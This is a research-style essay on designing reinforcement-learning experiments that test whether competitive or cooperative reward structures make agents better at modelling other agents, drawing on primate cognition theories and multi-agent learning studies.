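# Designing experiments to test whether competition makes learning agents better at modelling others

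## The claim that competition produces mind-reading, and its rivals

Social cognition is the ability to infer what another agent wants, sees, believes or can do, and to use those inferences. Psychologists call the part that concerns mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, theory of mind. The influential Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis traces primuate intelligence to the demands of living among clever companions who are also rivals. Researchers in artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea, partly because several of their strongest game-playing systems learned against opponents that were also learning. To test whether competition itself improves social cognition, an experiment can train identical agents in the same environment for the same length of time, reward some for helping each other and others for beating each other, and then measure which are better at modelling others.

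### From rivalry to mind-reading

Apes solve hard reasoning problems in the laboratory, but the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, found little in their practical lives that called for such reasoning. The gorillas he watched in the Virunga mountains had plentiful food and few predators, and chimpanzees can learn a technique like fishing for termites by trial and error or by copying. He concluded that the hard problems were social. An animal in a complex group gains from keeping the group intact and also from outmanoeuvring its members, so it has to predict what the others will do even as its own actions change their behaviour.

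The proposed cause is a feedback loop. An individual that predicts its fellows slightly better than they predict it gets more food or more mates and leaves more offspring, who inherit the skill. As the skill spreads, rivals become harder to outwit, so the old level of skill no longer brings an advantage and selection favours a higher one. Humphrey called this an evolutionary "ratchet". *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop in terms that also apply to machines: better social cognition helps an individual to predict and control others and makes it harder to predict, which leads to an arms race. Humphrey expected the process to stop, most likely when settling social arguments took more time than the animals could spare.

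Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten named the hypothesis in a 1988 book, and the name has misled people. In *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (2018), Byrne points out that the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and alliances as much as deception. Monkeys groom unrelated individuals who later help them in fights, so generous behaviour may eventually bring a selfish benefit. Hopper, van de Waal and Caldwell (2018), in *Celebrating the Continued Importance of “Machiavellian Intelligence” Thirty Years On*, call it a common misconception that the hypothesis concerns only competition. Humphrey thought the chief role of creative intellect was to hold society together.

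There is a narrow claim, that opposed interests drive social cognition, and a broad one, that living among individuals whose interests partly conflict drives it. People who expect competitive training to produce mind-reading machines usually have the narrow claim in mind. It is also much easier to test, and it could turn out to be false without weakening the broad claim.

Evidence from primates has not settled whether competition produces mind-reading. Much of it consists of correlations across species. *Monkeying around*, from the University of St Andrews, describes a comparison in which the volume of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, predicted how often a species practised tactical deception. But species that differ in their social lives also differ in diet, body size and ancestry, and Hopper and colleagues cite later work in which diet predicted relative brain size better than sociality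 did. Byrne argues that most primate manoeuvring needs only a good memory, sharp perception and quick learning, with no representation of anyone's mind. He adds that the species with the best evidence for theory of mind, the great apes and some crows and parrots, do not live in especially large groups, whereas several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape. He also concedes that no one has ever stated clearly enough what the hypothesis or its competitors predict.

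### Cooperation, mixed motives, or complexity of any kind

In *Cooperation and human cognition* (2007), Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello accept that competition shaped primate minds in general, but argue that what is distinctive in human cognition came from cooperation. They call this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children's thinking takes shape through their dealings with other people. Their proposed mechanism starts with shared attention. When a child and an adult attend to the same toy, and both know it, the child can notice that the adult sees it differently, and so gains the notion of a perspective. Following the adult's gaze to another spot teaches the child only that there is something else to look at. Years of conversation, with its misunderstandings and requests for clarification, later lead the child to the idea that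 someone can hold a false belief. The support comes from experiments with apes and small children, in which chimpanzees made much better use of what a rival could see than of helpful pointing.

Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, later went further and derived humans' distinctive cognition, communication and social life from collaboration for mutual benefit, beginning when humans came to depend on one another for food. Their account still involves some conflict of interest, since it includes social selection against cheaters. A 2017 review, *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, objects to the starting point, arguing that monkey and ape societies already rest on cooperation, above all against predators. If the objection is right, comparing more primate species will not provide a clean case of competition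 without cooperation.

A third view credits situations that mix competition and cooperation. A buyer and a seller need each other to make a deal but disagree about the price, so the buyer gains from knowing what the seller wants and what the seller thinks the buyer wants, and vice versa. *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*, a master's thesis (Berends, 2024), attributes this mixed-motive hypothesis to the AI researcher Rineke Verbrugge. The argument for it is that many animals compete and cooperate without any clear sign of reasoning recursively about what others think, so neither pressure alone seems to explain why humans do it. But Berends also found a problem for the hypothesis. In the simulated population, agents without theory of mind outlasted the rest because the others took too long to reach agreements, which is close to a problem Humphrey had worried about.

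Another rival explanation is that unpredictability favours theory of mind, whether the other agents compete or cooperate. In simulated negotiations, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) found that theory of mind brought higher scores in more changeable environments, and they suggest that humans' recursive theory of mind may have evolved for complex and unpredictable conditions. By extension, a scheming opponent is only one source of unpredictability, and a team of varied and erratic allies might favour theory of mind just as much.

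### How artificial agents learn from one another

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more frequent. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action, usually by assigning each action a probability. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win might earn 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the learner, the agent whose social cognition we are studying, starts by playing each move a third of the time against a partner that always plays Rock. ("Partner" here means the other agent, whether ally or opponent.) Paper beats Rock, so training raises the probability of Paper until the learner plays almost nothing else. This partner is frozen, meaning its policy does not change while the learner trains.

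In multi-agent training, several agents learn in the same environment, and each faces co-learning partners that adapt to it. Self-play is the special case in which the learner faces copies of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, if the learner favours Paper, its copy learns to play Scissors. Rock then becomes the best reply, then Paper again. Training may keep cycling or may settle on playing each move with probability one third, which is the game's equilibrium and can't be exploited by any opponent.

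The equilibrium player also ignores its opponent. Against the partner that always plays Rock, it averages 0 points a round, where a player that had noticed the pattern would earn close to 1. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) use this case to show that an unbeatable policy can reflect no understanding of the partner. This is a gap in the narrow claim, because an arms race rewards modelling the opponent only as long as the opponent has habits worth knowing, and competition tends to remove such habits. Richer games leave more to find out, but Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that even there, as skill rises in two-player games of pure conflict, the useful strategies shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, and the agents stop meeting anything new.

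### What an agent may have learned about its partner

An agent can succeed with a partner by using very different kinds of knowledge. The simplest is a habit that suits one familiar partner. A learner trained against a partner that always plays Rock wins every round by playing Paper, but it has learned nothing about partners. If that partner is replaced by one that always plays Scissors, the learner loses every round until it trains again.

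A learner that has met many partners may keep a running estimate of which type it is facing. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found such estimates in agents trained in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two cooks share the reward for the soup they deliver. The partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and the learner could decide which job the partner did. The learner's recurrent network carried a memory from each step to the next but had no special part for modelling others. After training with many partners, it matched unfamiliar partners to their faster job more closely, and delivered more soup, than a network trained with one constant partner.

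The researchers also trained probes, small models that read a given fact out of a network's internal activity, to recover the partner's two speeds. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data. They improved as the learner interacted with the partner, and they did best on networks trained with many partners. This is good evidence that the networks form an estimate of the partner during the encounter. But the probes also improved somewhat on the single-partner networks, so a network may carry information about the partner that its policy does not use. Probe results should therefore be paired with behavioural results. Every agent in this study shared its partner's reward, so agents can learn to track a partner's abilities without competition. The study had no competitive version, so it cannot show whether competition would have made this tracking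 better or worse.

The most demanding sense of mind-reading is representing what the partner sees or believes. Unlike a property of the partner such as speed, a belief is about how things are from the partner's point of view, and it can be wrong. Van der Vaart and Verbrugge, in *Agent-based Models for Animal Cognition* (2008), describe two rules that an agent might evolve. Under the first, it hides its food whenever it sees another agent. Under the second, it infers that another agent oriented towards it can see it, and hides its food for that reason. Both rules can lead to hidden food, but only the second gives the agent a reason to leave its food alone when the other is facing away.

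Behaviour alone may not separate these cases. Riemer and colleagues note that an agent can predict a partner perfectly from a cue that always accompanies the partner's real reasons. They consider the difference between relying on the cue and understanding the reasons unimportant in practice, but it matters when comparing training conditions, because the two may no longer occur together in a situation new to the agent. A separate problem appeared in their experiments, where some open language models could predict that a partner would keep playing Rock but still played all three moves about equally often. These models did not use their predictions, which falls short of social cognition as defined here.

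### What each account predicts

The test compares reward structures, meaning how the agents' rewards relate to each other. In the cooperative condition, all agents receive the same reward. In the zero-sum condition, one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss. In the mixed-motive condition, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

| Account | Expected result if only the reward structure differs |
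|---|---|
| Competition (the narrow Machiavellian claim) | Zero-sum learners model others best. Their lead grows with training if the partners learn too, and is smaller with frozen partners, which cannot respond to the learner's progress. |
| Cooperation (the Vygotskian hypothesis) | Cooperative learners do best, most clearly where the task turns on another's perspective or belief. Zero-sum learners may keep up in judging what a rival wants or sees. |
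| Mixed motives | Mixed-motive learners beat both other groups, chiefly where they must reason about what the partner thinks of them. |
| Social complexity | The groups come out about equal, provided that their partners are equally numerous, varied and changeable. |

Most of the theories concern animals and people, so these predictions had to be adapted to learning agents. The adaptation is loosest for the Vygotskian hypothesis. Moll and Tomasello believe that human infants are biologically prepared for shared goals and shared attention. An untrained network is not, so a poor result for cooperative learners would count only weakly against the hypothesis. Byrne's broad version of Machiavellian intelligence fits the mixed-motive row better than the row named after it. An experiment too small to detect any effect would seem to confirm the complexity account.

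### Why test the claim on artificial agents

Humphrey ended his essay by calling for a laboratory test of social skill, and suggested that a computer-controlled "social robot" might serve as the partner. Making the subject artificial too solves a recurring problem in animal studies. A chimpanzee that takes the food a dominant rival cannot see may understand seeing, but it may instead have an inborn liking for food behind barriers, or have learned that such food is safer without knowing why. In a simulation, van der Vaart and Verbrugge argue, the experimenter controls the agents' evolutionary history, has a complete record of what they have learned from, and can inspect their internal representations. They preferred explicit if-then rules to neural networks, which they thought were too hard to interpret. Probes have since made networks easier to interpret, but only for facts the experimenter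 thinks to look for.

The two also sketched an experiment to compare agents that must hide food from one another with agents that must cooperate to obtain it, and to test which population evolves representations more like a theory of mind. They called the sketch overly simplified. One problem is that hiding food and obtaining it together are different tasks, with different things to see and do, so a difference between the two populations might have nothing to do with competition.

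The famous demonstrations of competitive training have the same problem on a larger scale. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues survey systems that mastered Go, Capture the Flag, StarCraft II and Diplomacy, but describe no control version of any of them with the same network and training and a shared reward. Competition also brought other advantages. Self-play supplies an opponent of about the right strength at every stage, whereas a beginner that trained against a grandmaster would never win and so would have no reward to learn from. The StarCraft system also trained against several separate pools of opponents, each of which forced it to learn particular strategies, and the Diplomacy system included a language model. Any of these could have produced the skill. The demonstrations also mostly measured how well the systems played, and a player can be unbeatable without paying any attention to its opponent,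 as in rock-paper-scissors.

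## Changing the payoffs from cooperative to zero-sum and nothing else

To change only the rewards, an experimenter can start with one game in which the players' interests partly conflict, then compute cooperative and zero-sum rewards from the original ones.

### Splitting a game into a common part and a conflict part

Let R1 and R2 be the rewards of the two players at any step of the original game. Define

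C = (R1 + R2)/2 and D = (R1 − R2)/2.

C is the players' average reward, and D is half of player 1's lead over player 2. Player 1's reward R1 equals C + D, and player 2's reward R2 equals C − D. No other values of C and D satisfy both equations, so every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a game of pure common interest and a zero-sum game.

Kalai and Kalai used the split in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (2010) to work out a fair agreement between players who can sign contracts and pay each other, and published a later version of the theory as *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013). In one of their examples, player 1 can do nothing, or can act, which costs player 1 $1 and gives player 2 $101. If player 1 acts, C = 50 and D = −51. If not, C and D are both zero. Each player's "coco value" (short for cooperative-competitive) is the best result in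 the common game plus what that player can guarantee in the zero-sum game. This is $50 + $0 for each player, so player 1 should act and player 2 should pay player 1 $51.

An experimenter can use the same split to set the degree of conflict by giving player 1 a payoff of aC + bD and player 2 a payoff of aC − bD.

| a | b | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | C | Cooperative |
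| 1 | 1 | R1 | R2 | The original, mixed-motive game |
| 0 | 1 | D | −D | Zero-sum |

In the $101 example, a cooperative player 1 acts, and a zero-sum player 1 does nothing. A short program between the game and the agents can compute the cooperative or zero-sum rewards after every step, so the game itself does not change.

Some games can't serve as the starting point. Chess is already zero-sum, so C is always zero and the cooperative version would reward nothing. In Overcooked-AI, the shared kitchen of the previous section, D is always zero, so there is no zero-sum version. Games that either player can walk away from cause a subtler problem. If two negotiators each earn nothing without a deal, then in the zero-sum version any deal gives one of them less than the other, and that one would do better to refuse. Well-informed agents would stop making deals, which would leave little to learn.

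The two players' rewards should also be of similar size before the split. Kalai and Kalai describe two hot-dog sellers, one of whom nets $0.20 per hot dog and the other $2. C then depends mostly on the second seller's earnings, and D mostly falls as those earnings rise. The first seller would therefore learn either to help the second or to hurt its sales, and the first seller's own sales would hardly count in either condition. Rescaling R1 and R2 to the same variance before the split avoids this.

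### Making the rewards equally strong

Even then, C and D usually differ in size. Suppose that R1 and R2 each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.6. Then

Var(C) = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6)/4 = 0.8

Var(D) = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6)/4 = 0.2.

When two rewards tend to rise and fall together, their average varies a lot and their difference varies little. Switching from (1, 0) to (0, 1) would therefore remove the common interest and halve the standard deviation of the reward. Doubling D quadruples its variance to 0.8, the same as in the cooperative condition, so the zero-sum condition should be (0, 2).

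The same correction also gives intermediate levels of conflict if a = cos θ and b = 2 sin θ, with θ between 0° and 90°. C and D are uncorrelated because R1 and R2 have equal variance, so each player's reward has variance 0.8 cos²θ + 0.2 × 4 sin²θ = 0.8 at every angle. The correlation between the two players' rewards is cos 2θ, which falls from 1 in the cooperative condition (θ = 0°) to 0 at 45° and −1 in the zero-sum condition (θ = 90°). At 26.6°, the game is the original with all rewards reduced by about 11%, and the correlation is 0.6.

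For a general correlation r, the multiplier for D is √((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is about 4.4 at r = 0.9. A multiplier this large also amplifies any random noise in the difference between the two rewards, which is a reason to choose a starting game with a moderate correlation.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how an agent learns, because learning algorithms contain parts that don't scale with the reward. Many add a small bonus for random behaviour to keep the agent exploring. If the reward is halved and the bonus is not, the bonus counts for twice as much relative to the reward, and the agent explores more. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, list other such parts, including limits on the size of each update.

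*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that rescaling the reward more than doubled the average reward a widely used learning algorithm achieved on three simulated walking tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) also found large effects, but they were inconsistent, and in one case the agent failed to learn at all when the multiplier was below 0.01. Without the correction, zero-sum learners might therefore model their partners worse merely because their rewards were half as large.

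The mean reward also matters. D averages zero between equally skilled players, because neither stays ahead, but C usually does not. Suppose that C averages 3 points a step and that the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step of delay. In a long game, its expected future reward is then about 3/0.01 = 300 points. A cooperative learner has to estimate this large number before it can detect the much smaller differences between good and bad moves, while a zero-sum learner starts near the right value. Schaul and colleagues note that dividing rewards by their standard deviation doesn't remove this problem.

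*Reward Centering* (2024) shows that standard methods perform much worse when the experimenter adds a constant to every reward, and that subtracting the average reward fixes this. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that this also works for deep networks. Both papers study tasks that never end. If agents can end a game early, adding a constant can also change which policy is best, since an agent that loses a point at every step has a reason to end it. Every episode should therefore last the same number of steps, so that the experimenter can safely subtract a constant from each reward.

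Automatic normalisation does not always solve these problems. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) includes a proof that a basic type of reinforcement learning is unaffected by scaling or shifting the reward, provided that each agent's returns (its total rewards from a given step onwards) are recentred and divided by their standard deviation in every round of training. The proof assumes that the shift adds the same amount to every return. However, in the training of language models, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that when almost all rewards are alike, the standard deviation becomes tiny and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences. This is more likely to happen to cooperative agents that have mastered their task than to evenly matched opponents, who still win some games and lose others.

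It is better to fix the multipliers and constants in advance, using pilot games from both conditions. The variances will still diverge as the agents improve, so it is worth repeating the experiment with automatic normalisation to see whether the result holds.

### What else changed when Pong became cooperative

An early and often-cited comparison shows how much else can change when the level of conflict changes. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained pairs of agents on the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each paddle was controlled by its own network, whose only input was the screen and whose possible actions were to move up, move down, stay still or serve. A player that missed the ball always lost 1 point. The reward for scoring was +1 in ordinary competitive Pong, and the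 researchers lowered it in steps to −1, so that both players lost a point whenever the ball went out.

Each pair trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps, or 12.5 million steps in all. The two networks then played 10 test games, each ending when one player reached 21 points. The table gives the averages over those games, with the spread between games after the ± sign.

| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Serving time (frames) |
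|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (competitive) | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 114 ± 40 |
| +0.75 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 ± 0.06 | 129 ± 39 |
| +0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 ± 0.03 | 148 ± 41 |
| +0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 276 ± 39 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 408 ± 101 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 449 ± 100 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 433 ± 99 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 592 ± 302 |
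| −1 (cooperative) | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 393 ± 139 |

Competitive agents hit the ball at sharp angles, so it bounced off the walls and was harder to return. Cooperative agents sent it straight across, and sometimes both paddles settled at the top edge of the screen and passed it back and forth indefinitely. This is why the rallies in the last two rows are so long, and they vary so widely because the agents did not always reach that position.

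If the reward for scoring is ρ, the split gives C = (ρ − 1)/2 at each point, and D is (ρ + 1)/2 for the scorer and −(ρ + 1)/2 for the other player. Lowering ρ from +1 to −1 removes the conflict, as intended. But if the players score equally often, it also lowers the mean reward per point from 0 to −1 and its standard deviation from 1 to 0. A competitive agent can gain or lose reward at each point, whereas a cooperative agent always loses the same amount, whoever missed the ball.

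One result of this was that the agents learned not to serve when ρ was zero or less. The player that has just scored has to serve, and at those values a rally could bring it no gain and would probably bring a loss. The agents' serving times of around 400 frames are what chance would produce, since 1% of the test moves were random and one action in four was a serve. The two conditions therefore differed in how the agents spent their time, for a reason unrelated to modelling the other player. A game that serves automatically and lasts a fixed number of steps would avoid the problem.

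In the journal version of *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) multiplied the rewards so that the absolute values for scoring and missing had the same sum in every condition. But the two extreme conditions already had the same sum, 1 + 1, so this correction did not change the difference in mean and spread between their rewards.

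Neither version supports a conclusion about social cognition, because all three measures describe play and none can distinguish an agent that anticipates its partner from one that follows the ball. The journal version adds a test against unfamiliar opponents, in which competitive agents that had learned together beat an agent trained against the game's built-in player by 21 points to 2 on average. This suggests that training against an adaptive opponent produces more robust play than training against a scripted one, but the test included no cooperative agents.

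The ± figures come from 10 games between the same two trained networks, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Neither version reports training any pair again from scratch. The odd jump in wall bounces at +0.25, for example, may be a quirk of a single training run.

### Adjustable conflict between agents that communicate

Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) vary the conflict more neatly in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. A sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle. The sender knows its own target and sends a message, the receiver picks a point on the circle, and each player loses the angular distance from that point to its own target. The experimenter chooses the angle between the targets. At 0° the players want the same point, while at 180° their losses always add up to 180°, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

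This design largely avoids the scaling problem. If the receiver picks a point at random, each player's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0° to 180°, with an average of 90°, however far apart the targets are. So at the start of training, only the relation between the two losses differs between conditions. The 90° average also helps distinguish communication from manipulation. The players are communicating if the messages bring both losses below 90°, and the sender is manipulating the receiver if the sender's loss falls below 90° while the receiver's rises above it.

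Noukhovitch and colleagues trained agents five times per setting and found that communication grew with the players' common interest, but could still arise when they were partly in competition. This result concerns whether messages are useful to both sides, not how well either agent models the other, because a receiver that learns to ignore an opponent's messages may understand that opponent very well.

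*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) has the same difficulty. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent had its own hidden values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree in time. Selfish agents earned the value of their own share, R1 or R2, while prosocial agents each earned R1 + R2, which is 2C. The study therefore compared the mixed-motive game with the cooperative one and had no zero-sum condition.

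The agents could use binding proposals, free messages made of arbitrary symbols, both, or neither. With messages alone, prosocial agents reached 99% of the highest possible joint reward, against 95% with no communication. Selfish agents reached 75% with messages and 77% without. Probes trained to recover the second agent's hidden values from the messages and the item pool were right 81% of the time for prosocial pairs and 25% for selfish pairs, where chance was about 20%. These averages come from 20 training runs, far more than in the Pong study, but Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce the result for the message channel.

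*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) distinguishes between signalling, where a message carries information about the sender, and listening, where the message affects what the receiver does. The probes measured signalling, so they don't show that cooperation made the agents better at reading each other. They showed that the second prosocial agent announced what it wanted, which makes its partner's task easy. A selfish agent has good reason to conceal what it wants, so its partner has to infer this from its offers. There is some sign that selfish agents did so, because when they exchanged proposals, they came closer to the best joint division as the negotiation went on.

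Cao and colleagues also rescaled the rewards, dividing each selfish agent's reward by the value of the whole pool to that agent, and the prosocial reward by the highest possible joint value. Both rewards then have a maximum of 1, but their typical sizes differ. For example, if a pool is worth 76 to one agent and 57 to the other, with a best joint value of 77, a division that gives them 37 and 35 produces rewards of 0.49 and 0.61 for selfish agents, and 0.94 each for prosocial agents. The learning algorithm subtracted a running average of past rewards, which should remove most of the difference in mean, but any difference in spread would remain.

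Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020) controlled more carefully for the size of the reward in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*. Their teams of two exchanged messages to identify an object's attributes. In the competitive version, a team that failed while its rival succeeded received ten times the normal penalty. A harsher penalty might improve learning by itself, so the researchers also trained a single cooperative team that received the harsh penalty for every mistake. It got 49.7% of new cases right, close to the ordinary cooperative team's 45.6% and well below the winning competitive team's 68.5%.

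That control is worth copying, but the comparison has another flaw. The competitive figure covers only the winners, the team in each pair that mastered the training cases first. The losers scored 43.8%. The fairest comparison is with pairs of cooperative teams that trained separately, where the better team scored 57.8% and the other 38.3%. Averaged over both teams in each pair, competitive teams scored 56% and cooperative teams 48%, a small gap given that scores varied by about 20 percentage points or more between the 10 runs. The game was also not zero-sum, since both teams could succeed.

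### Changing the learner's payoff or the partner's

Moving from the cooperative to the zero-sum condition changes both players' rewards, the learner's from C to D and the partner's from C to −D. Penny matching shows why it helps to change them one at a time. Each player shows heads or tails, and in the cooperative version both win a point if the coins match and lose a point if they differ. Reversing either player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum.

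One way is to change only the partner's payoff, so that the learner is still rewarded when the coins match but the partner is now rewarded when they differ. If the partner is frozen, this changes nothing for the learner, which gets the same reward as before for the same choices. If the partner is still learning, it will learn to avoid whatever the learner shows instead of settling on a match. Any effect on the learner must come from this change in the partner's behaviour, which a later section covers.

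The other way is to change only the learner's payoff, so that the partner still wants a match and the learner wants a mismatch. Suppose a frozen partner shows heads 80% of the time. A learner that wants a match should always show heads, and earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points a round on average. A learner that wants a mismatch should always show tails, and also earns 0.6. Both learners have to discover the same fact about the partner and gain equally from it, so a competent experiment should find no difference in social cognition between them. This makes penny matching with frozen partners a good trial run, because if one group does come out ahead by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up is favouring it.

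Most games lack this symmetry. In the fruit negotiation, a learner that earns C should give each item to whoever values it more, so it needs to know whether the partner's value is higher or lower than its own. A learner that earns D gains from every item it keeps, and gains most from the items with the highest combined value to the two players. Changing the reward therefore changes which facts about the partner are useful, as well as how the learner should use them. How useful these facts are depends on the task and the partners, so an experimenter has to measure it.

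For any game, the two changes give four combinations.

| | Partner earns C | Partner earns −D |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner earns C** | Cooperative | The learner works for the common good, and the partner for its own lead |
| **Learner earns D** | The learner works for its own lead, and the partner for the common good | Zero-sum |

When partners are frozen, only the learner's reward matters, so comparing the two rows shows the effect of that reward alone. All four combinations are informative if the partners also learn, but comparing the rows then no longer isolates the effect of the learner's reward, because the partner adapts to the learner.

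Cao and colleagues came close to this comparison. They trained one agent, either selfish or prosocial, with ten partners, of whom one or five were prosocial. In some runs, the agent could see which partner it was facing. With one prosocial partner and only proposals allowed, knowing the partner's identity raised the selfish agent's score against that partner from 0.81 to 0.96 when the agent moved first. The prosocial agent's score rose only from 0.91 to 0.95. The agents' internal codes for their partners also separated selfish partners from prosocial ones, even where this knowledge did not lead to better deals.

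This result is not clear evidence that self-interest makes an agent attend more closely to its partners. The selfish score was the agent's own reward and the prosocial score was the joint reward, so the two gains are not on the same scale. A selfish agent also has more to win by recognising a generous partner. And the partners kept learning throughout, so those that trained with the selfish agent may have behaved differently by the end from those that trained with the prosocial one.

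## Choosing partners and tasks that make modelling others worthwhile

An agent has reason to model its partner only if doing so earns it more reward. The size of this gain depends on the game, the mix of partners, and whether the players' interests conflict. An experimenter comparing two reward structures should therefore first measure the gain under each.

### The value of partner information

Suppose that a learner meets partners of several types, and that type k makes up a share pₖ of them. Let r(a, k) be the average reward that policy a earns with type k. The value of partner information is

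V = Σₖ pₖ maxₐ r(a, k) − maxₐ Σₖ pₖ r(a, k).

The left-hand sum is the informed score, which a learner earns if it knows each partner's type and plays the best policy for that type. The right-hand term is the uninformed score, which a learner earns by playing the one policy that does best on average over all types. V is never negative, because an informed learner could also play that one policy, and it is zero if a single policy is best with every type.

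In penny matching, suppose that half the partners show heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. A learner that knows its partner's type earns 0.6 points a round, as in the previous section, whether it wants a match or a mismatch. If it doesn't know the type, heads comes up half the time overall, so every policy earns 0. V is therefore 0.6 in both conditions.

A learner with memory can recover part of this value by watching its partner. If it bets on whichever coin the partner has shown more often, it earns nothing on average in round 1, 0.36 in round 2 and 0.53 in round 6. Over a ten-round episode it averages 0.44 per round, while a learner without memory can average at most 0.

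Variety among partners does not guarantee that V is positive. If half of them show heads 80% of the time and the other half 60%, a learner that wants a match should always show heads, so knowing a partner's type doesn't help. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives an example in which the partners behave in opposite ways. Six players start with 40 points each and can contribute up to 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, they risk losing whatever they have kept. When the other five always contribute nothing, the sixth can't bring the pool to 120 alone and should contribute nothing. When the other five always contribute 4, the pool reaches 120 without the sixth, who should again contribute nothing, so V is zero.

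If the partners always pay 2, however, the pool reaches 120 only if the sixth player contributes 20. If the risk of loss is 90%, and the learner is equally likely to meet partners who always pay 4 or partners who always pay 2, an informed learner keeps 40 points with the first group and 20 with the second, an average of 30. An uninformed learner does best to pay nothing, which leaves it 40 points with the first group and an expected 4 with the second, an average of 22, so V is now 8 points.

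Rahman, Cui and Stone apply the same principle to the choice of training partners in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023). They found that choosing partners by general measures of diversity doesn't always produce the most robust agents, and instead generate partners that together require all the different best responses. Their games were all cooperative, but the principle holds for opponents too.

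### When the partner learns too

V can fall to zero in both conditions if the partner learns alongside the learner. Suppose the partner in cooperative penny matching happens to show heads slightly more often than tails. The learner then earns more by showing heads, which gives the partner a stronger reason to show heads, and soon both always do. Once they have settled on this convention, the learner gains nothing by watching the partner.

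In the zero-sum game, the learner also responds to the partner's slight preference by showing heads, but the partner then switches to tails and the learner follows. As in rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is random play. No policy can exploit random play, so information about the partner is again useless.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, showed that a convention can largely replace knowledge of others. Four agents each chose an action and predicted the actions of the other three, and they shared a reward for correct predictions. Each agent could see the previous actions of two neighbours. Agents with memory scored 9.97, close to the maximum. But "blind" agents, which observed nothing, scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without. The agents had made their own actions predictable, so they no longer needed to observe one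 another.

When Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed rules, the scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every kind of agent. They then trained new agents alongside two fixed partners that repeated cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles and predict the next action. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same networks could therefore learn to predict their partners' actions, but did so only when no convention was available.

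In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated penny matching, a zero-sum game. The two players averaged −0.03 and 0.03 points a round, about what random play would earn. In the stag hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after a stag but can safely catch a hare alone, nine pairs in ten settled on hares.

The researchers also trained a "shaper", an agent that kept a running count of past outcomes while its opponent went through several rounds of learning, and updated itself only afterwards. It averaged 0.99 points a round at penny matching, almost the maximum. In the stag hunt, it led its partner to hunt stags, which raised both players' average from 1.30 to 3.96. So it is worth exploiting how a co-learning partner learns, but ordinary training gives an agent little chance to do so. The agent forgets each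 episode when the next one begins, and its own policy changes as fast as its partner's.

Learners in zero-sum games do not always settle on fixed strategies. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that under a broad family of learning rules, the players' strategies keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started, from nearly every starting point. Their average play can approach the equilibrium while their current play circles around it. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) explains that most methods for making current play converge add a penalty to the players' payoffs, and that this penalty needs careful tuning. The exploration bonus described in the previous section can act as such a penalty, so whether an opponent ends up playing randomly or keeps cycling may depend on how the bonus is tuned.

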